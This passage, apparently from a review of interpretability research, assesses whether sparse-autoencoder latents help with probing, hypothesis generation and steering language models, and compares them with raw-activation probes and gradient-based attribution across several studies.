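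However, the researcher has to find the right latents with the same few labels, and chance correlations are strongest when labels are few. The encoder also computes the latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some of the information it has.

### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the hypothesis on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, to harder ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, and the researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

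They trained the probes on the activation at each text's last token. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference and trained a logistic regression on them with the lasso's ℓ1 penalty. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

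Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

With so many SAE probes, one would often look good on the test set by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods who, for each task, picks the one with the best validation score and applies it to the test set. By this measure, dictionaries are useful if adding SAE probes to the quiver raises the test score.

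| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the score |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Raw activations better on average |
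| Shifted data | Test texts of a different kind, for eight tasks | Raw activations better on average |

The quiver only makes sense if the validation examples resemble the test examples. They do not when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activation.

The practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks under standard conditions and for up to 40 under harder conditions. So the SAE probes often looked best on the validation data without being better on the test data. With few labels, validation scores are so noisy that using them to choose a probe could miss a modest advantage. But in direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression in every condition.

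Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a second negative result, from a study by Wu and colleagues. On synthetic texts about 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did. The four included logistic regression on activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present. In response to the two studies, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority.

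### Latents that stop working on new texts

The poor results on shifted data are the most surprising, because a latent that represents a concept should respond to it in any kind of text. Kantamneni and colleagues shifted the data by translating some test texts into another language, changing the names in others, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active on the French one. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not reflect this difference between languages. The latent was a good detector for the English phrase, but it did not represent living rooms in general.

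Irrelevant latents explained less of the problem. The researchers took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had a language model rank their descriptions by relevance to the task. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered it by much more.

In his thesis, Engels treats these experiments as a test of whether autoencoders find a model's "true" features, and takes the outcome as a sign that they do not fully capture those features. That inference assumes that a dictionary of true features would give a probe more than a mild advantage over the raw activation, which Kantamneni and colleagues themselves question. They suggest repeating the test on small models whose features researchers already know.

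Newer types of autoencoder have not changed the result much. Across eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly over time but varied much more from one dictionary to another.

### Why another study found an advantage

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with the same family of models and dictionaries. Their tasks included detecting toxic messages in several languages, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They summed each latent's strength over all the tokens in a text, set totals above 1 to 1 and all others to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting values for all the latents.

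For toxic messages, the training data ranged from 5% to 100% of the available texts. The table gives the approximate range of F1 scores for each method.

| Input to the probe | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All latents, as zeros and ones | 0.85–0.90 |
| Raw activation at the last token | 0.80–0.85 |
| Latents with the largest mean differences | 0.75–0.80 |

The main problem with this comparison is that the latents came from every token, while the raw activation came only from the last one. An insult near the start of a long message may leave little trace in that activation. The latents' advantage could come from using the whole text, even if the dictionary contributes nothing.

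Kantamneni and colleagues had already tested this explanation on 60 of their datasets. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probes use each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the raw activations an equivalent way to use the whole text. If xₜ is the activation at token t, their probe computes

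Σₜ wₜ(xₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q).

In this probe, a trained vector q determines how much each token counts, and a second trained vector, v, determines the score that the token contributes. Adding the probe to the baselines reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%.

A baseline can also perform poorly because of how it combines tokens. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They took the maximum across tokens of each latent for the SAE probes, and of each raw activation coordinate for the baseline. Taking the maximum suits latents, since each is meant to represent something on its own, but individual residual stream coordinates have no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly.

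Differences in the tasks and in how each study selects latents may also matter, as Gallifant and colleagues suggest. Replacing the latents' strengths with zeros and ones is probably not the explanation, because Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and found no significant benefit.

Even taken at face value, the scores give little support to the original hypothesis. If it were right, a few latents should be enough, but in this study the probes on a few selected latents did worst. They did better when Gallifant and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, where selecting 10 to 50 latents gave a higher average score than using all of them, with less variation. If latents were especially helpful when labels are scarce, the gap between latents and raw activations should also widen as the training set shrinks, but the study reports no such widening. Its smallest training sets may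 not have been very small, since 5% of 5,000 texts, for example, is still 250.

### New combinations of concepts

A probe can also fail on texts that combine familiar concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts in two dimensions. We can take these to be the three arrows for French, tennis and questions. Suppose every training text is either in French and about tennis or a question about tennis, and each concept present has a strength between 0 and 1. The probe has to detect French at a strength above 0.5.

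The vector (1, 0.58) does this perfectly on the training texts. Its dot product with the activation equals the strength of French on a French text about tennis and is never positive on a question about tennis.

| Text | Strengths (French, tennis, question) | Activation | Dot product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, about tennis | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | French |
| Slightly French, about tennis | 0.3, 1, 0 | (−0.2, 0.87) | 0.3 | Not French |
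| Question about tennis | 0, 1, 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | Not French |
| French question | 1, 0, 1 | (0.5, −0.87) | 0 | Not French |

The probe gets the last text wrong, and no text of that kind was in the training data. More examples of the first three kinds would not help. The activation still determines the answer, because it lies between the arrows for French and questions, and adding the two at strength 1 reproduces it exactly. A method that breaks each activation into a few directions can therefore handle new combinations if it has the right directions.

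The researchers tested this on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, keeping some combinations of concepts out of the training set. They computed feature strengths with FISTA, an algorithm that solves a lasso problem separately for each activation. When FISTA used the true dictionary, a classifier trained on these strengths was about 97% accurate on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. This partly answers the doubt about whether true features would help a probe, at least for new combinations in artificial data.

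When FISTA also had to learn the dictionary, it still beat a linear probe on up to 500 concepts, with 92% accuracy against the probe's 83%. With 10,000 concepts, the strengths it found correlated with the true ones at only about 0.3 on average. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

To find out which part of the autoencoder was at fault, the researchers kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. More data did not solve the problem either. On a task with 100 concepts, FISTA learned a nearly perfect dictionary from 1,000 examples, while the autoencoders still did worse with far more. Choi and colleagues' simulations gave a similar result, although their own method, ConSDL, did learn large dictionaries.

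On real models, the advantage of FISTA was small. The table gives the average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets.

| Model | Raw activation | Autoencoder | FISTA with learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not test new combinations of concepts here, because no public benchmark holds out such combinations in natural text. The results therefore show only that the method works on ordinary test data with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. A gain of less than 0.2 percentage points over a plain probe would rarely justify the extra computation.

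### Many transcoder latents are close to neurons

A researcher with few labels could also select neurons instead of dictionary features, since neurons require no further training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input and so are meant to describe its computation.

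For a fair comparison, the researchers made the neurons sparse too. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, kept about 50 of the strongest on each token, and set the rest to zero. On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, these sparse neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders the researchers tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

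One reason is that many of the latents are nearly copies of neurons. The researchers call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder weights both match those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, these latents make up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. Because they are active much more often than other latents, they account for 58% and 83% of all latent activations in those two models.

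Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers changed the random seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With one million latents, 22,000 had a match, and more than half of them were not neuron features. The counts for large dictionaries therefore do not support the paper's claim that only neuron features recur.

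Transcoders were clearly better at representing specific two-word phrases. The researchers selected the best unit for each of 1,500 phrases and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase in 76% of cases for transcoder latents and almost never for neurons, even though the selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 on the labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same problem with neurons for compound words. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents a narrow concept, and comparisons based only on such scores may underrate dictionaries.

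The results also apply only to MLPs, since a dictionary for the residual stream has no neurons to copy.

### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that the negative results concern known concepts, whereas dictionaries are best at discovering unknown ones. A probe that predicts which headlines people click on is one long list of weights, which does not show what the popular headlines have in common.

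They add that unreliable latents can be useful for discovery. A latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it may still give a researcher the idea that surprise attracts clicks. The researcher can then label headlines for surprise and test the idea without using the latent again.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one of the best latents responded mainly to full stops, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of those labels were doubtful. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time.

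The researchers also found both problems with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts it scored highest or where it disagreed with the labels. They still see some advantage in dictionaries, because descriptions of latents are already published and latents can separate independent patterns that a single probe would combine.

The strength of this reply depends on what someone needs dictionaries for. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. For example, a company that wants to detect harmful requests already knows what it is looking for.

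### Generating hypotheses with a lasso

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence for discovery. Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts with texts and a target, such as headlines and their click rates.

1. Convert each text into an embedding and train a TopK autoencoder with about 1,000 latents on the embeddings.
2. Use a lasso to predict the target from the latents, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 latents have non-zero weights.
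3. Have a language model describe what the texts that strongly activate each selected latent have in common. Each description is a hypothesis.

The lasso chooses latents, but the researcher will test descriptions, so a predictive latent is useful only if its description fits. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on what can go wrong. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and C be 1 when the text contains the described concept. If the target Y lies between 0 and 1, the separation score S(Z) is the difference between the average of Y when Z is 1 and when Z is 0, ignoring the sign. S(C) is the same for the concept. Then

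|S(C) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(C = 0), P(Z = 0)),

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent.

Suppose a latent is active on 10% of headlines, and those headlines beat a rival version 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others. The latent's separation score is then 0.16. If the description has a precision and recall of 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the concept's score must be at least 0.10. With a precision and recall of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.22, and the bound no longer guarantees any relationship. Since automatic descriptions are often less accurate than this, the held-out test matters more than the theorem.

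For that test, a language model labelled new texts for each described concept, and the researchers used all 20 concepts together to predict the target. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for 20 tests. The table compares the method with BERTopic, which groups similar texts into topics, and with two methods that rely more heavily on language models to propose concepts.

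| Significant hypotheses out of 20 | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 |

With this correction, most of the 45 associations are probably real, but they are modest. On headlines, all 20 concepts together gave an AUC of 0.69, and no significant concept exceeded 0.58 on its own. Headlines that mentioned photographs or other images did better, and those that asked the reader a question did worse.

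The dictionary does seem to help. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that selecting coordinates of the embedding directly, without an autoencoder, gave worse hypotheses. On speeches in Congress, lists of characteristic phrases from an earlier study predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding the method's 33 significant hypotheses raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrases. The method costs only about $1 for 200,000 restaurant reviews, because a language model has to describe only the selected latents.

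A hypothesis can be statistically significant without explaining the target. The website that published the headlines showed users different versions at random, so differences in audience don't explain the differences in clicks. But two versions usually differ in several ways, and the concept in the hypothesis may not be the one that affected clicks. For speeches, a latent for North Dakota may predict a speaker's party only because of who represented the state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) therefore changes the selection step to account for other variables that the researcher specifies. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines large sets of SAE features with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses, and uses dictionaries that researchers trained on other texts.

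None of these results shows that discovery works with few labels. Movva and colleagues selected latents using 8,800 pairs of headlines, 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. By the earlier formula, the best of 1,000 irrelevant latents could correlate with the target at about 0.04 in a sample of 8,800, but at 0.36 in a sample of 100. Associations as weak as those in the headlines would be indistinguishable from chance in the smaller sample.

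## Do features chosen by correlation affect the model's output?

A latent used to form a hypothesis about headlines only has to track something in the text. But researchers often want to change a model's behaviour, so they find latents whose strength varies with that behaviour, such as refusing a request, and then ablate or steer them. A latent can pass every test of association, including knockoffs, and still have no effect on the output.

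### A perfect predictor with no effect

Suppose latents A and B have the same strength on every text, and the network computes its output from B alone. On three texts, both latents have strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and the output has the same values. A probe on A predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. The slope implies that adding 1 to A alone will add 1 to the output, but the output will not change.

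More texts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The table shows four networks that give identical outputs on all three texts.

| How the network computes its output | Outputs on the three texts | Effect of adding 1 to A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| 10B − 9A | 0, 1, 2 | −9 |

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Observed activations show how the output varies only along the directions in which those activations differ from one another. If the average edit has any component outside those directions, it can change the output by any amount, positive or negative, in networks that agree on every observed text. In that case, no score computed only from the activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in means or a probe's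 weight, can determine the edit's effect.

The activations of n texts differ in at most n − 1 independent directions. Guo and colleagues evaluated prompts in groups of at most 11, so the activations in each group differed in at most ten directions, in a space of thousands of dimensions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions, partly because the groups were so small. With many thousands of varied texts, the activations might differ in every direction, and this particular proof would no longer apply.

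### Using gradients to estimate an effect

Researchers who have the network itself don't need to infer its response from observed texts. They can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. Let x be the activation, F(x) the output and Δ(x) the edit that an intervention makes. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

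α = average over texts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x),

where ∇F(x) is the gradient and the dot is a dot product. If A and B are the coordinates and the output depends only on B, the gradient is (0, 1). Adding 1 to A is the edit (1, 0), and the dot product is zero, which is correct.

To estimate what ablating each latent would do, a researcher can proceed as follows.

1. Run the network on a prompt and record the latents' strengths and the log-probability of the right answer.
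2. Run the calculation backwards, as in training, to get the gradient of that log-probability at every token.
3. For each latent, multiply its atom by minus its strength, which gives the edit, and take the dot product with the gradient.
4. Average the results over the prompts.

Only the second step takes much compute, and the same gradient works for every latent. This method is called attribution patching. Neel Nanda described it in 2023 as a fast substitute for activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one prompt into another and reruns the network each time.

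### Where a probe goes wrong

A linear probe also implies a prediction about an intervention. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average change in whatever the probe reads gives a predicted change, ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that its difference from the attribution is exactly

ρ − α = s + c − e.

They give a small example of each term in which the other two are zero.

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
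|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| c, omitted variable | Two equal coordinates | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| e, edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. The line through the two observed points of x³, at x = −1 and x = 1, has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The probe measures how the output differs between texts, while the attribution measures how the output responds to a small change in one text.

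The problem with latents A and B comes from the omitted-variable term. Whenever A rises in the observed texts, B rises too, so the probe's estimate of A's effect includes B's effect. The same error occurs across tokens if the probe reads one token and the intervention also changes others.

The third term arises when the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. Setting an activation of 0 to 0 is an edit of 0, and the gradient there is 0. Setting an activation of 2 to 0 is an edit of −2, and the gradient there is 1. The products of edit and gradient are 0 and −2, which average to an attribution of −1. The probe instead multiplies the average edit of −1 by its slope of 0.5, which gives −0.5. The third term is zero for steering with a fixed vector, because every text gets the same edit. It can be large for ablation, because most latents are inactive on most texts.

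The last example also shows that the attribution can be less accurate than the probe. Setting the activation to zero leaves the output unchanged on one text and lowers it by 1 on the other. The average drop is 0.5, which matches the probe's prediction. The attribution is twice as large because it is calculated as if the slope at an activation of 2 stayed the same all the way down to 0.

### Tests on four models

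Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a published sparse autoencoder for one layer. Their eleven tasks included completing facts about countries and people, giving antonyms, naming the last letter of a word and doing simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so that the probes wouldn't merely tell one answer from another.

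Most of the latents were chosen with FDFI, a measure of how much each variable contributes to a prediction that allows for correlations between variables, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. These latents had therefore passed a fairly careful test of association, but for a typical one, the attribution of a steering edit was only 3–5% of the change that a probe implied.

A separate steering test used the ten latents per task with the largest probe slopes. The slopes overstated the actual effects by a factor of about 130 to 400, depending on the model. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task and was almost exactly the right size. However, the steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. A gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, so the agreement between the attribution and the actual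 effects mainly confirms that the calculation is correct.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole contribution. The researchers ablated single latents in seven to nine tasks per model and compared each prediction with the resulting change in the answer's log-probability. The errors below are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
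|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes predicted the sign of the change correctly less than half the time. They use only the last token of the prompt, so they predict no change when a latent is inactive there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Average error is a fairer comparison, and the gradient had lower errors too, though by much less on the Gemma models. On those models, its predictions correlated with the actual changes at only about 0.6, compared with over 0.9 on the other two models. So the gradient was better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

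Giving the probes an average over all tokens removed most of the zero predictions, but between 16% and 54% of the new predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution.

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected and ranked 39 latents for this task. Ablating the first-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second edit was a quarter the size of the first. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. Their rule required the attribution-based selection to have the larger effect, and only one combination of model and task qualified, so the example illustrates the gap but doesn't show how often it occurs.

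A further comparison on held-out prompts gives better evidence about selection. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers ablated sets of up to ten latents, each chosen by a different rule. In all 28, the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope. They also had a larger effect than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 combinations, but the average advantage was not statistically reliable. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and it favours attribution, the only rule that selects latents for a large effect on the answer's log-probability.

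### Steering with the latents people have labelled

These experiments measure the probability of a single answer, but people who steer a model usually want it to write coherently about a topic or in a certain way. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of steering in *AxBench*, using the same kind of benchmark as for concept detection. For each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and steered the model towards each concept while it answered ordinary instructions.

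A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (L). The score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/L),

or zero if any rating is zero. A fluent reply that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. One with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

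Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either. They also did worse than adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which Wu and colleagues computed from at most 144 labelled examples. ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one direction to detect the concept and steer towards it, was the best of the interventions on activations.

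The comparison favors the autoencoders less than it appears to. Every concept had a corresponding latent, but the match relied on an automatic description of the latent, and such descriptions are usually based on the texts that activate it. The other methods could use examples of the concept itself. The autoencoders' poor scores may therefore reflect badly chosen latents as much as badly learned atoms.

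### Choosing latents by what they do

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, describe and retest their method. It first multiplies a latent's atom by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into predictions, which shows which tokens the atom favours. It then amplifies the latent and checks whether those tokens become more likely. For the favoured tokens, let r be the best rank among the model's predictions, p the highest probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in

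(1 − r/V) × p

when the latent is amplified. If the best of the tokens goes from a negligible probability to first place with a probability of 0.3, the score is about 0.3. A latent that detects a concept accurately but does nothing to the predictions scores about zero.

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the change in the log-probability of the most likely next token. They trained 90 autoencoders for three models, covering five autoencoder types and six sparsity levels. They tested steering with different selections of latents using the AxBench score, which has a maximum of 2.

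| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both kinds of selection raise the scores considerably in relative terms, but the scores remain low. The paper claims an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. This matches the difference between two average gains over no selection, 128% and 75%, so it is in percentage points. The relative improvements calculated from the scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. Even these are probably too high, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

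Selection also changes which concepts enter the average. If the latent for baseball steers badly, leaving it out raises the average but doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards baseball.

The study's main question was whether dictionaries with more interpretable latents steer better. The researchers measured interpretability with SAEBench's test of automatic descriptions, then compared the dictionaries' rankings on interpretability and steering using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable of two dictionaries always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relationship. Before selection, τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs. After selection by change in confidence, τ was 0.08, not significantly different from zero.

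A good average description score is therefore a poor reason to choose one dictionary over another for steering. The result is weaker evidence about individual latents, because the interpretability score covers the whole dictionary while the steering score covers only the selected latents. A well-described latent might still be a better choice than a badly described one in the same dictionary.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer some evidence for that in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced automatic descriptions with the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A latent predicts a tag such as "baseball" if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored every pair of latent and tag by F1, adjusted for how common the tag is. They then discarded latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs, choosing a separate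 steering strength for each latent.

With these choices, Gemma Scope latents came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but not to its score for prompting. The test was easier in one respect, because the researchers kept only concepts with a well-matched latent in the dictionary. Still, even latents selected without the output score affected the text in the way their tags suggested.

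The two studies correlate latents with different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen used a human label for the subject of each post in a varied collection, while Guo and colleagues used small differences in the model's confidence among prompts that shared the same answer. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball and rarely elsewhere is a reasonable candidate for making a model write about baseball. Correlation with a well-chosen label may therefore be a fair way to choose latents for steering, even if correlation with the output is not.

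### A wrapper for interventions

Selecting latents by their measured effect resembles the wrapper methods of classical statistics, which test features by training a classifier on them. Here the researcher instead changes each latent and runs the rest of the network, which stays fixed and needs no retraining.

Intervening on every latent still takes too much computation. The dictionary that Guo and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 latents, so steering with each one on all 1,755 test prompts would take 230 million runs of the network. Using gradients instead would take 1,755 forward and backward passes, plus some dot products that need little computation. Ablation requires fewer runs than steering because a researcher can skip every latent that is inactive on a prompt. A sensible compromise is to shortlist latents by gradient-based attribution and then intervene only on those.

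The approach shares two weaknesses with wrappers. The best of thousands of measured effects is likely to be an overestimate, so the final test needs new prompts. Testing latents one at a time can also miss those that matter together. Suppose two latents have strengths A and B, both equal to 1, and the output is the smaller of A + B and 1. Ablating either latent leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero, but ablating both latents reduces the output to 0.

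### What gradients and effects leave open

An attribution is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant along the edit. Guo and colleagues tested this by steering with their FDFI-selected latents at larger strengths. The unit in the table is the highest strength the latent reached on the test prompts. An estimate counts as a failure if it differs from the actual effect per unit of steering by more than half the estimate.

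| Strength added | Cases where the first token of the answer changed | Failed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | 5–22% | 4–24% |
| 5 × maximum | 30–68% | 65–74% |

The estimate is therefore inaccurate for most steering that is strong enough to change the answer often. It can also be inaccurate when several latents are ablated at once. On a prompt about the language of Italy, the summed gradients predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely, but ablating either set made it less likely. Methods that use several gradients along the path of the edit, or second-order terms, can reduce such errors but require more computation.

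A measured effect also doesn't establish what a latent represents. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd in the "Turkish" example made the right answer more likely, as it did on two other prompts, where the answers were "Arabic" and "Italian". The latent might represent a competing answer such as English, general uncertainty, or something with no simple name. The change-in-confidence measure is even less specific, because it doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely.

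Testing a description requires an outcome that the description predicts. The concept rating in AxBench measures such an outcome for steering. Chanin and colleagues measured one when they ablated the latent for "short", which reduced the model's preference for the letter S. However, adding a large multiple of an atom may push the activation far from anything ordinary text produces. If the model then starts writing about baseball, the atom can cause that behaviour, but the model may not rely on the same direction when it reads about baseball in normal use.
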